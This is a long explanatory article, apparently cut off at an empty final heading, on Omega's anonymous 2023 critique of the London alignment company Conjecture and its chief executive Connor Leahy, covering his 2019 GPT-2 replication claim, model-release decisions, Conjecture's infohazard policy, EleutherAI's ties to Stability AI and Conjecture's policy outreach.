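# Omega's 2023 critique of Conjecture's leadership, Connor Leahy, and the company's public and policy conduct

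## The critique, its anonymous authors and the company it judged

Conjecture is a for-profit company in London that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. On 12 June 2023 two anonymous authors, writing as Omega, published a long critique of the company on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In 2023 the movement supplied much of the money and many of the recruits for AI safety work. LessWrong shares many of the EA Forum's readers, and many alignment researchers post there. The critique was the second post in a series titled *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Omega judged Conjecture's research weak, questioned the honesty of its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and advised people not to work for the company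 or fund it until it changed.

### Conjecture in June 2023

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021. Leahy and Black had earlier helped found EleutherAI, an open-source AI research collective, and according to Omega they started a company partly out of frustration with the collective's loose organisation. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that develops core software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. Conjecture began with four employees and, according to LinkedIn, had at least 22 when Omega wrote.

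The company raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly as commercial investment. The backers it named included Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; the investor Daniel Gross; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX; and Arthur Breitman, co-founder of Tezos. Omega wrote that Conjecture then sought another round from investors sympathetic to EA, largely failed, and turned back towards venture capital.

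Until November 2022 Conjecture's researchers focused on interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its outputs. They then turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems of limited ability that reason in humanlike steps. Omega estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, such as a transcription tool called Verbalize. Conjecture was also the financial host in London for MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train newcomers to AI safety, so it had more standing in the field than its research record alone would explain.

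### Omega and its series

Omega described itself as one technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and one non-technical member of the EA community. Its membership was different for the first post in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, on the Californian non-profit Redwood Research. Two technical researchers, one senior and one junior, wrote that post with others who had spent time in the Bay Area safety community.

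Omega chose organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. It left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, because others had already criticised them at length. Redwood, with a little over $21 million in all, was an obvious candidate. Conjecture, at roughly $10 million, barely met the threshold. Omega defended the threshold by arguing that a large organisation could rebut weak arguments with a small fraction of its resources. It said it would not scrutinise an individual or a small organisation this closely, though much of the Conjecture post is about one individual, Connor Leahy.

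Omega gave no reason for the series in the post. When commenters asked, Omega explained that many people were trying to enter AI safety and tended to choose employers by prominence, as judged by funding, media coverage and volume of output. Criticism of those employers circulated in private conversations that junior people did not hear, and Omega wanted to make it public.

Omega planned to critique Anthropic next. It announced the post in June 2023 and asked for reviewers, but there is no sign that the post ever appeared. In July 2026 Omega's LessWrong account still listed only the Redwood post, the Conjecture post and a later general introduction. In the Conjecture post, Omega compared the company with Anthropic several times but left its fuller judgement of Anthropic for the missing post.

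Omega kept editing the Conjecture post on the EA Forum until 16 June (the revised version), while the LessWrong copy largely preserves the wording of 12 June (the original version).

### The charges against Leahy

Omega set out four concerns about Leahy's "character and trustworthiness", and ranked them by importance:

1. Leahy and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to outsiders several times, including to funders and governments.
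2. Through EleutherAI, Leahy had helped to bring about Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Omega held that he had thereby added to race dynamics, the competition between AI developers that pushes each to move faster and take less care.
3. In 2019, as an undergraduate, Leahy had overstated an achievement when he claimed to have replicated GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had built.
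4. Leahy had changed his position more than once on whether developers should release large language models to the public.

The evidence is strongest for the charges at the bottom of this list. The GPT-2 claim, the model releases and the links between EleutherAI and Stability AI are all publicly documented, though readers may disagree with Omega's interpretation of them. Omega relied on unnamed sources for the charge it ranked highest, misrepresentation.

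Omega also credited Leahy with being highly driven and with building a medium-sized organisation in his early twenties. It said he had shown that he would listen to arguments about safety and change his mind, for example when he delayed the release of his GPT-2 replica. It considered even a partial replica impressive work for an undergraduate and noted that he had publicly admitted the replica's faults. It generally welcomed his advocacy for AI safety but disliked the framing of some of the resulting articles.

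Omega told a commenter that it had added the paragraph on Leahy's good qualities, and reworked the passage on GPT-2, after Conjecture objected to the draft. On balance it was "still fairly concerned". It named three things that might improve its opinion: a solid plan for balancing profit and safety, significant improvement in how Leahy and Conjecture presented themselves to outsiders, and Leahy's acknowledgement of his part in forming Stability AI.

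A founder's character matters at any young company. Omega gave three reasons why it mattered more at Conjecture:

- The company was building relationships between governments and the AI safety field, and Omega had heard several accounts of it misrepresenting itself.
- Leahy, as chief executive and main stakeholder, would have to hold out against pressure from others with a stake in the company to develop more capable AI.
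- Conjecture's infohazard policy, its internal rules for keeping dangerous research secret, made Leahy the only person who could see every project.

On secrecy, Omega pointed out that employees have restrained technology companies before. Google, for example, withdrew from Project Maven, a contract with the US military, after its staff protested. Staff cannot protest against work they do not know about, but Omega was unsure how serious a problem this was in practice.

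The argument from government relations relies on disputed reports of misrepresentation. The arguments from commercial pressure and secrecy do not depend on those reports, because they would apply to any founder with Leahy's position and access, however honest. They are really arguments for outside checks on the company.

### Two layers of anonymity

Omega withheld its authors' names and, for its gravest claims, its sources' names too. Each omission deprives the reader of something different.

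The authors stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation and thought that signing the post would be professionally unwise. They argued that their criticisms stood on their own. Readers can check the claims that come with a link, such as the published test scores for Leahy's GPT-2 replica, without knowing who made them. But how much weight to give the verdict that most of Conjecture's research was poor depends on who made it. Readers also cannot tell whether the authors competed with Conjecture for money or staff, or had fallen out with someone there. Omega itself warned readers not to assume that it was unbiased or had nothing to gain.

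The hidden sources are a bigger problem for readers. Omega reported that Conjecture had overstated its stature to government, but readers cannot find out which officials heard this, when, in what words, or whether Omega's source was in the room. Conjecture can hardly answer a charge with so little detail, as Omega conceded. Omega instead gave its own assurance that the sources were credible and of high integrity, but the people giving that assurance were also anonymous. One commenter, who thought Omega was acting in good faith, pointed out that trust the authors had earned under their own names could not support claims they made under a pseudonym. Omega later acknowledged that when the authors were themselves the primary source, they often could not say so without revealing their identities. A claim with no source attached may therefore be the authors' own recollection.

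As a remedy, Omega told readers to speak to people they trusted and draw their own conclusions. That works for someone with contacts in the field, but Omega said it was writing for newcomers, whom it described as having none.

### Conjecture's reply and the alleged leak

Omega sent Conjecture a draft and published the company's full reply beneath the post. Conjecture's executives called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They said it contained inaccuracies, criticised strategies the company had already dropped, and alluded to private conversations too vaguely for them to respond. They agreed that Conjecture's research output had been weak and noted that they had already written about this in public. They refused to go through the draft line by line, asked Omega to rewrite it as a set of questions or at least make it more balanced, and repeated a standing offer to debate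 anyone. They suspected that the attacks on the company's reputation stemmed from a disagreement over strategy. They wrote nothing specific about what Leahy had told investors or officials.

Parts of Conjecture's reply were written in response to a harsher version of the post than the one published. The executives complained that Omega had written nothing positive about Leahy and had treated mistakes he had admitted as "low-integrity" behaviour, but the published post includes some praise for him and doesn't use that phrase.

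The executives' most serious accusation was that most of the post drew on private discussions and documents, and that Omega had not disclosed this. In August 2022 Conjecture had discussed its plans in a private Slack channel with about 15 regrantors, people given money by a funder to grant to others, and with the team of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund attached to Bankman-Fried's exchange, which collapsed that November. The executives argued that either someone had leaked the material to the authors or one of the authors had been involved in the regranting, and that either way somebody had broken a mutual confidence. They offered to publish the whole conversation if the other participants agreed.

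Omega denied the accusation. It replied that more than 90% of the post rested on public information and on its own views, formed in conversation with Conjecture and others in the field. It identified two details that Conjecture might have in mind, a conversation about the company's early research priorities and some figures for its growth plans, and removed both. Omega wrote that the claims about misrepresentation had not come from those discussions or documents, and it encouraged Conjecture to publish its past plans.

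The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it combines verifiable facts with opinions. Omega also did not explain how it had obtained the two details it removed, or whether either author had been in the channel, so it remained unclear whether the details were leaked. The answer would matter more for judging Omega's conduct than Leahy's, since leaked information can still be true. Omega's denial rules out one possible origin of the misrepresentation claims but does not identify another.

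### How readers took it

Readers scored the post very differently on the two sites. Both sites show a score called karma, which is upvotes minus downvotes, with established users' votes counting for more. A LessWrong commenter found that the post had 154 karma from 136 votes on the EA Forum and 24 from 105 votes on LessWrong. The low score from so many votes on LessWrong means that its readers were divided rather than indifferent. Neither score measures whether readers believed the charges. Omega guessed that some early upvoters wanted to encourage criticism in general or to see what others would say, and that some might be its own reviewers.

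Many of the written comments were hostile. A commenter whom Omega addressed as Marius also had doubts about Conjecture, but thought the critique was only partly warranted and far too confident for outsiders. Another reader summarised the post as twelve criticisms and wanted to hear more about only three, none of them an accusation of dishonesty: the company's rapid growth, its plan for balancing profit with altruism, and how easily Leahy or the owners could overturn the infohazard policy. A self-described friend of Leahy, who had known some of Conjecture's founders in the early days of EleutherAI, shared Omega's frustration with the research but found the passages on Leahy's character unconvincing. On the EA Forum, a user named TheAthenians asked why Omega wrote critiques instead of balanced evaluations. Omega answered that organisations already make the positive case for themselves when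 they recruit and raise money, and that nobody gains much by pointing out the negatives.

A later EA Forum post, *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, demanded that Omega immediately disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and that the AI safety and EA communities agree on principles for anonymous criticism. It also suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations privately check an anonymous critic's credentials and interests. Such a panel could have told readers whether Omega's authors had a stake in Conjecture's failure, but it could not have vouched for the unnamed sources without speaking to them as well.

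*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* was not signed either. A commenter remarked that if people needed a throwaway account even to criticise Omega, the fear of consequences was strong and Omega's caution looked justified. The writer replied that there was no inconsistency, because anonymity had its uses but needed some means of verification. The writer would gladly be verified. EA Forum readers had voted the post down to minus 25 at one count.

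Soon after the Conjecture post, Omega's non-technical author published reflections on it, writing that the reception had been much more critical than expected. Omega had sought out reviewers likely to disagree, but they knew the field well, unlike many of the commenters. Omega had been advised after its Redwood post to state its conclusions more plainly. It did so for Conjecture, and the author thought this bluntness was why readers found the post so strong. The author called the post "both too short and too long", with too few explicit comparisons to other groups' research and a great deal of context for newcomers. Some parts lacked detail because the technical author was short of time and had not thought the detail critical. For the next post, Omega planned to find reviewers more like its typical readers, hire a copyeditor and look for more technical help. Omega also softened its advice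 about jobs at Conjecture within days of publication, but it withdrew none of the four charges against Leahy.

The same author had soured on anonymity. After the Redwood post, the author had written that anonymity made the criticism better, because there was less ego in it and no reputation to protect. But the author took the comments on the Conjecture post hard, and suspected that people would have phrased them differently to a named person.

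## What public documents show about Leahy's past statements and decisions

Readers can check three of the charges, and two of those are well documented. Leahy wrote publicly about his GPT-2 replica while working on it, and both EleutherAI and Conjecture published their reasons for releasing or withholding work. The links between EleutherAI and Stability AI are harder to trace, and Omega is the main source for several of them.

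### The GPT-2 replica

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. On 6 June 2019 Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, published two posts announcing that he had replicated the full model. He planned to release it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

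In the more technical of the two posts, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on cloud services. Google gave him the computing power for training, which was the expensive part, through a research programme. In a 2026 note quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Andrej Karpathy, one of Conjecture's later backers, put the cost of OpenAI's own training run at about $43,000. Leahy also listed the differences between his model and OpenAI's. He had collected his own training text, used a different method of adjusting the parameters, and guessed at details that OpenAI's paper left out.

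A week later he took the claim back. In his *Addendum* of 13 June he reported that, after help from OpenAI with the evaluation, it was "safe to say that my model is not as powerful as OpenAI's". The scores he gave were perplexities, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it assigned to the words that did come next:

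perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th word. (In practice models work with both whole words and fragments.) A model that always gave the right word a one-in-20 chance would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better.

Omega compared three perplexities on WikiText2, a test made from Wikipedia articles: 43.79 for Leahy's model, 18.34 for the full GPT-2 and 29.41 for the smallest GPT-2. The inverse of each figure is the typical probability the model gave to the right word, about 2.3% for Leahy's model, 5.5% for the full GPT-2 and 3.4% for the smallest. The smallest GPT-2 did better than Leahy's model with 117 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many. Omega was right that Leahy's model was not a replication. The model also did slightly worse than the best published result before GPT-2, which Omega gave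 as 39.14.

The 43.79 figure comes from Leahy's corrected evaluation, which was part of his retraction, not his original claim. He published results on two other tests alongside it: LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Leahy's score as a multiple of GPT-2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
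| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

Leahy's WikiText2 figure for GPT-2 differs from the one Omega took from OpenAI's paper, but by too little to matter. Omega picked the test on which Leahy's model came closest to GPT-2. The other two tests would have made him look much worse.

Leahy explained his mistakes in the *Addendum*. His code for computing the scores was flawed, and he had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. He had let training and test data mix, which inflates a model's score because the model has trained on some of the answers. He had also produced his sample texts with a version of the model from about halfway through training, and had not taken the time to evaluate how strong the model was. He wrote that he had "acted rashly" and "did something stupid".

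Leahy appears to have been careless and then candid. He announced a replication before he had properly tested whether he had one, and Omega could fairly call that a lack of rigour. He would have been dishonest only if he had known the model was weak, and his conduct suggests he did not. He had promised to release the model within a month, after which anyone could have tested it. He had also disclosed on 6 June that he saw little reason to keep test data separate, so a careful reader could have spotted one of the flaws before he admitted it. When the corrected scores came in, he published all three.

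Omega's addition to one quotation makes Leahy sound vainer than he may have been. Leahy had written, "I got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on", and Omega explained the last phrase in square brackets as "something potentially impressive". Leahy had spent that week arguing with people about whether the model was dangerous, so he may equally have meant something potentially harmful.

The *Addendum* itself contains a better example of overconfidence, which Omega did not mention. Leahy wrote that he believed he had found the faults holding his model back and that they were "easy to fix". He later warned users, in notes to his code, published as *GPT2* by ConnorJL, that he had not managed to match the original model's performance and did not know why.

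*OpenGPT-2* describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling replicated the full GPT-2 model soon afterwards, with perplexities similar to OpenAI's. They released their replica before OpenAI released its own model. Leahy's original claim was wrong, but given their success it was not outlandish.

Omega treated the episode as evidence of what Leahy was like in 2023, writing that it had seen no sign that his behaviour had "dramatically changed". That passage gave no later example of a false technical claim. Without one, the episode shows how Leahy handled a mistake as a student four years earlier, and he handled the correction better than the announcement.

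### Releasing and withholding models, 2019 to 2022

Omega's complaint about inconsistency covers a longer period. By 6 June 2019 Leahy had published his training code and two smaller models: a weaker version of the smallest GPT-2 and one slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version. Omega dated this release to July and called it hasty, because people with plenty of computing power but little skill could use the code to train something better. The earlier date slightly strengthens Omega's criticism, because it means the code for making the full model was already out when Leahy was asking the public for reasons to withhold that model.

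He then spent a week reading replies and talking to people. He spoke with OpenAI staff for an hour and remained unconvinced, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed his mind. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, posted on 13 June, Leahy announced that he would hold the model back. He still stood by most of his earlier case for release, but was persuaded by the precedent that withholding it would set. He believed that someone would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. He called the decision mostly symbolic because his own model had turned out so weak.

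In November 2019, OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2, in which it had published larger and larger versions. Leahy released his own full-size model about a week later, on 13 November. A better model was already public by then, so his release was hardly another change of mind.

The larger shift came with EleutherAI, which set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 but kept the model itself behind a commercial service. The collective defended its plan in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which Omega dated to June 2021. It gave three main arguments:

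- Some safety research, such as interpretability, needs direct access to a large trained model. GPT-3 had been around for some time without catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to study.
- More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded groups were already building their own.
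- Restricting language models would not protect society from disinformation. Troll farms were cheap and already at work, and people needed to study the attacks and develop defences.

EleutherAI also said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do. Its case for openness therefore applied to models that others had already matched or overtaken.

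In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. According to the paper quoted in *EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B release*, the developers knew of no larger model of its kind that anyone could download. Omega found Leahy's arguments for release plausible and accepted that the question was contested, but it called EleutherAI's lack of any gesture towards publication norms an "unforced error". EleutherAI could, for example, have given vetted researchers early access.

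That criticism points to a real inconsistency in Leahy's record. In 2019 he argued that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when those concerns might be mistaken. Two years later, EleutherAI wrote that the alarm over language models had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre" and kept working on an open version of a model that OpenAI was restricting. Leahy's view of the models had changed little since his first posts, but he had become much less willing to defer to people who disagreed.

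### How Conjecture's secrecy policy worked

Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022. The policy covered anything that might help others build more capable AI sooner, such as code or a theory for training models faster. Conjecture expected its alignment researchers to come across such ideas by accident. The policy excluded information that was merely embarrassing.

Conjecture justified strict limits on sharing secrets by calculating how likely a group was to keep them. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is about 74%. Conjecture concluded that a secret shared with the whole company would leak.

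Staff had to classify every project as secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list could know about a secret project. Private projects were open to looser groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable had to start as secret. People working on secret projects could tell colleagues only that they had such work.

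As "appointed infohazard coordinator", Leahy had access to every project. If he was unavailable, the role passed to Gabriel Alfour, then Sid Black, then a colleague named Adam. Leahy could veto adding someone to a secret project even when the whole team agreed, and he had the final word when the team was divided. If someone leaked a secret, he alone decided whether it was deliberate, and a deliberate leak meant immediate dismissal. Those who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision, and the company noted that his reputation was at stake.

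Some of the rules constrained Leahy. He had to justify refusing a researcher's request to make a project secret, and he could not declassify a project unless every member agreed. Conjecture also required a strong majority of trusted outsiders to approve private work before it was published. It was considering the well-known alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for this role, but had not yet confirmed anyone. If Leahy was accused of leaking something deliberately, Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside help. The whole company was to review the rules every quarter.

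These checks were mostly designed to stop dangerous information from getting out. They did little to address Omega's worry that staff cannot object to work they do not know about. Alfour, who would judge an accusation against Leahy, was his co-founder.

Omega thought Conjecture's policy was stricter than Omega would recommend, and doubted that it would last. As far as Omega knew, Leahy could overturn it as chief executive, as could a majority of the owners, and he owned a significant stake. Conjecture asked employees to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the rules, but Omega found nothing that legally required the company to follow the rules. Conjecture had cited the policy as a reason to trust it over other laboratories, but Omega thought this gave too much weight to a policy the company could drop.

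### Whether the reversal counts against him

One commenter on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* called this a poor criticism. The commenter argued that changing your mind in response to evidence is good, and that people will stop doing it in public if others treat it as a sign of bad character.

Omega agreed with the principle but denied that it applied. It said Leahy had moved from an organisation that did all its research in the open to a company with some of the tightest secrecy rules in the field, "without any substantial new evidence" and with little public explanation. Omega argued that if he could reverse himself that far when the world had barely changed, he might do it again. Another commenter found this unfair, since organisations often change course without warning and Leahy had moved in the safer direction.

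Omega overstated both extremes. EleutherAI had never promised to publish everything, and had named a kind of model it would withhold. The two sets of rules also mainly addressed different things. EleutherAI released models that lagged behind the best ones, while Conjecture wanted to protect new discoveries. Someone can consistently believe that releasing a copy of an old model does little harm and that publishing a new training method does a lot.

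Leahy had also explained his reasoning publicly before the policy came out. Answering a question about Conjecture's plans, he wrote that EleutherAI had run into difficulties with hazardous information because an open online community cannot easily contain it. He wanted sharing to be a deliberate choice, since nobody can take information back once it is out. He added that Conjecture would not publish its models by default but might do so case by case. Running an open collective for two years gave him some evidence for this approach, although Omega was looking for a change in the outside world.

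Leahy's explanation about the practical difficulties of an open community does not account for all of the reversal, because he had evidently also become more worried about small accelerations. In 2022 Conjecture told staff not to reveal even that they were interested in an already published technique for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to it. That is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's 2021 argument that nearly all the damage has been done once a paper is out.

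Omega's practical conclusion is sounder than its judgement of Leahy's character. An outsider deciding whether to rely on the secrecy policy needed to know only that Leahy had changed his mind before and might be able to change the rules, not why he had changed his mind.

Omega also used the exchange to criticise how confidently Leahy expressed his beliefs. It cited Leahy's forecast of a 99% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2100, an example it credited to Ryan Carey. Omega thought this was "far from demonstrating good epistemics", meaning good habits of forming beliefs. It suggested, charitably, that Leahy spoke more strongly than he felt or, more cynically, that he believed what suited his surroundings, favouring openness when EleutherAI's supporters rewarded it and secrecy when he worked with more cautious people.

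The forecast is weak evidence for either explanation. A commenter who also thought Leahy overconfident conceded that a figure above 90% could be normal. A forecast of 99% allows a tenth of the chance of being wrong that 90% does, but a single forecast about the year 2100 cannot show whether someone is usually too sure of himself. Leahy's "easy to fix" remark of 2019 is a smaller claim but a better test, because he soon found out that he was wrong. Omega based the cynical explanation on timing alone, and the same timing is consistent with Leahy having learned from running EleutherAI.

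### EleutherAI and the creation of Stability AI

Omega called EleutherAI "pivotal" to the creation of Stability AI. It argued that Leahy helped found and lead EleutherAI, an open collective that brought together people who could build large models. According to Omega, Emad Mostaque drew on those people for Stability AI, the company he founded, which then intensified the AI race.

The most important link is through recruits. Omega understood that Mostaque had been active on EleutherAI's Discord, the chat server where its members worked, and had hired much of his first team there. In February 2023, Mostaque said that "Eleuther basically split into two", with one part being Stability AI, which worked on making AI more capable, and the other Conjecture, which worked on alignment. The remark supports Omega's account, although Mostaque had an interest in claiming that his company came out of a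 respected collective, and EleutherAI continued as a separate organisation.

Stability AI also credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and a language model, StableLM, in April 2023. Omega did not say what the support consisted of. Stability AI, in turn, supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and for a time employed its key staff directly. By mid-2023 EleutherAI was moving its staff to a non-profit of its own, with both Leahy and Mostaque on the board. These arrangements show that the organisations were close, but they are not evidence that EleutherAI brought Stability AI into being.

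Leahy could have foreseen some of this. According to Omega, several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned him and EleutherAI that an open collective would be hard to control. CoreWeave, which gave EleutherAI computing power, also used its models to sell a text-generation service called GooseAI. Omega suspected that EleutherAI had spent less time on safety because it wanted to please sponsors like CoreWeave.

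It is less clear how much Stability AI added to the race. Omega pointed out that Stability AI called itself an AGI laboratory, had raised $100 million and released most of its work openly, which would make a future moratorium on AI development harder to enforce. But Omega also wrote that the company had made few advances in algorithms, and gave no evidence that the leading laboratories had moved faster because of it. One commenter questioned whether new competitors speed up progress, since they split investment and make it harder for any one company to earn the profits that would justify a very large investment.

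*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a plausible range of one to six months. Meta, with more experienced staff, would have saved only about two weeks on a model of GPT-3's size. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that open code mainly helps developers who are behind. If so, EleutherAI's releases would have brought more competitors into the field without speeding up the leaders much.

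The open models did, however, make research possible. Omega acknowledged that researchers had used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter EleutherAI model, to study how language models store facts, and that Jacob Steinhardt's academic lab used it widely. EleutherAI had also begun interpretability research, including the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's intermediate predictions. Omega nevertheless judged that the collective had "mostly failed" at its safety goals during Leahy's time and had published mainly research that made AI more capable. EleutherAI kept the same approach after he founded Conjecture. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, EleutherAI's executive director, Biderman, urged US senators to fund open research and warned them about growing secrecy in the field.

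Omega conceded that Conjecture had contributed far less to the AI race than OpenAI or Anthropic, but made no such comparison for EleutherAI or Stability AI. It considered OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world" and was undecided about Anthropic, which had also produced substantial safety research. Conjecture replied that Omega was blaming the wrong people for the race. It described EleutherAI's releases as small models whose harms and benefits were debatable, and did not mention Stability AI.

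Mostaque stepped down as Stability AI's chief executive in March 2024. The title of NYU's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’* includes the reason he gave. Scotti, a former head of research on AI and neuroscience at the company, later wrote in *Leaving Stability* that the company's role in open science had been pivotal but was over.

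## Media and policy outreach, and relations with other safety groups

By June 2023 Leahy was giving frequent interviews about the dangers of AI and meeting policymakers in Britain. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* Omega made four complaints about how he and Conjecture went about it, on very different evidence:

- Conjecture presented itself to government as a group of experts with stature in AI safety, which Omega said it was not. Omega had heard this from unnamed sources.
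- Conjecture's policy work was losing goodwill among policymakers. This also came from unnamed sources.
- Its message to officials and the press risked being alarmist and making the danger of human extinction less credible. Omega cited published interviews with CNN and the news site Sifted, in which Leahy called advanced AI "god-like".
- By acting alone, Conjecture might prevent other groups from forming important relationships with government. This was Omega's own prediction.

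### Standing, tone and goodwill

Only Omega's sources could say what Conjecture had told officials about its standing in the field. A commenter called TurnTrout asked Omega how it had judged Conjecture's actual standing. Omega replied that it considered Conjecture's people less expert than the leading researchers at groups such as Redwood, mainly because their research was weak. It said it had also spoken to many senior researchers and gathered that the field did not regard Conjecture as a top alignment organisation.

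Erik, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought this was the wrong test. In Erik's view, someone advising a government should have thought hard about the problem, know the range of opinion in the field and understand AI in general. Judging by his talks and podcasts, Erik thought Leahy did decently on all of these, and that the number of people with clearly more expertise was closer to ten than to a hundred. Erik would have objected if Conjecture had presented controversial views as settled, but did not know of it doing so and noted that Omega did not seem to be alleging it. Omega's only reply was to correct a mistake in its wording.

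Erik's test is better for judging whether Leahy was fit to advise. A minister who wants to know how people might lose control of an AI system needs someone who can explain the arguments clearly, and that person need not have published good papers. But an official may also take a speaker's stature as a sign that other researchers agree. If Conjecture did exaggerate its stature, Omega had a fair complaint even if the advice was sound.

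The complaint about tone is the mildest and the easiest to check. Omega said only that it doubted the word "god-like" was helpful, and it named nobody who had been put off by it. The reader who had summarized the post as twelve criticisms was usually glad to see Leahy quoted in an article and thought he had improved it. This reader, who claimed no expertise in public relations, asked Omega for specific examples of what Leahy had done wrong. Omega replied by quoting its own warning about alarmism. Another commenter asked whether raising the alarm might be the right response to an alarming situation.

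The report of lost goodwill is potentially the most serious of the four and has the least detail. Readers cannot tell who it came from. It might have been an official who had tired of Conjecture or a rival adviser who guessed that officials had, and those two sources would deserve very different weight.

### Whether the unilateralist's curse applies

Omega's worry about acting alone is an instance of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five campaigners share a goal, and each independently judges whether a blunt letter to a minister would help. The letter would in fact do harm, and each campaigner has a one-in-five chance of getting this wrong. If they vote, there is about a 6% chance that a majority wants to send it, but if any of them can send it alone, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten campaigners it rises to 89%. This can happen even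 when nobody is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

In policy work, similarly, an official who has sat through one bad meeting about human extinction from AI may turn down the next group that asks, even if that group is sensible. Campaigners therefore have a reason to consult one another and to take it seriously when most of the others would hold back.

In other respects the example fits badly. One interview rarely settles anything, because other people can give their own and officials hear from many advisers. Releasing a powerful model or founding an AI laboratory fits much better, because both are hard to undo. One commenter found it ironic that the EA movement talked so much about the curse when it had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

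The example also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If officials hear about a danger too late, the people who kept quiet have made a mistake too. Letting any one of the five campaigners block the letter gives the decision to the most timid of them, which is no better than giving it to the boldest.

When asked why it considered Leahy a unilateralist, Omega answered that building relationships with policymakers is unilateralist when it can reduce their goodwill. Nearly all lobbying could do that, so calling Leahy a unilateralist in this sense adds little to the report of lost goodwill, and the charge is only as strong as that report. Omega also mentioned Leahy's "unilateralist actions in the past" without listing them. It may have meant his model releases, which would fit the term better than his interviews do.

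### Conjecture's case against EA and the large laboratories

Conjecture's executives believed that the talk of unilateral action came from a dispute over strategy. They had criticised EA funders for backing OpenAI and Anthropic. They also thought that leading figures in AI safety around San Francisco were still supporting the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They wrote that Omega had assumed the Bay Area's strategy was right and treated Conjecture's alternative as a danger.

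One of their examples was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's non-profit, had tested the model for dangerous abilities beforehand. Conjecture thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4 at all, and feared that ARC's work had helped "safety-wash" the model, or make it look safer than it was.

The executives believed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and would have done so without pressure from investors. They said that OpenAI and DeepMind had written the goal of building artificial general intelligence into their charters. Anthropic had predicted in a pitch to investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. None of the three companies' leaders had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a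 pause. The executives argued that anyone who wanted to slow the AI race should campaign for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it.

Omega agreed with much of this. It shared the worry about EA's support for the large laboratories and called Conjecture's view of ARC reasonable, though it did not necessarily agree with that view. Omega did not think such opinions would make anyone an outcast, because many people in EA had said similar things, and it said these opinions had played no part in its critique. It was still concerned about Conjecture, regardless of what the other laboratories were doing.

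Conjecture's reply did not address the charge that it had exaggerated its own stature to officials, which could be true even if Conjecture was right about the laboratories. Omega could vouch only for its own motives, not those of its sources. If they worked for groups that Conjecture had attacked, that dispute could have biased their accounts without Omega noticing.

The quarrel also affects how much Conjecture should have deferred to other groups. In the example of the letter, a vote protects the campaigners only because they judge independently. If ties to the laboratories had shaped opinion across the Bay Area, as Conjecture implied, a large majority there opposing blunt advocacy was weaker evidence than its size suggested. But Conjecture was still more optimistic about such advocacy than the other groups, and people who are wrongly optimistic usually also have an explanation for why others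 disagree.

### Private feedback and public debate

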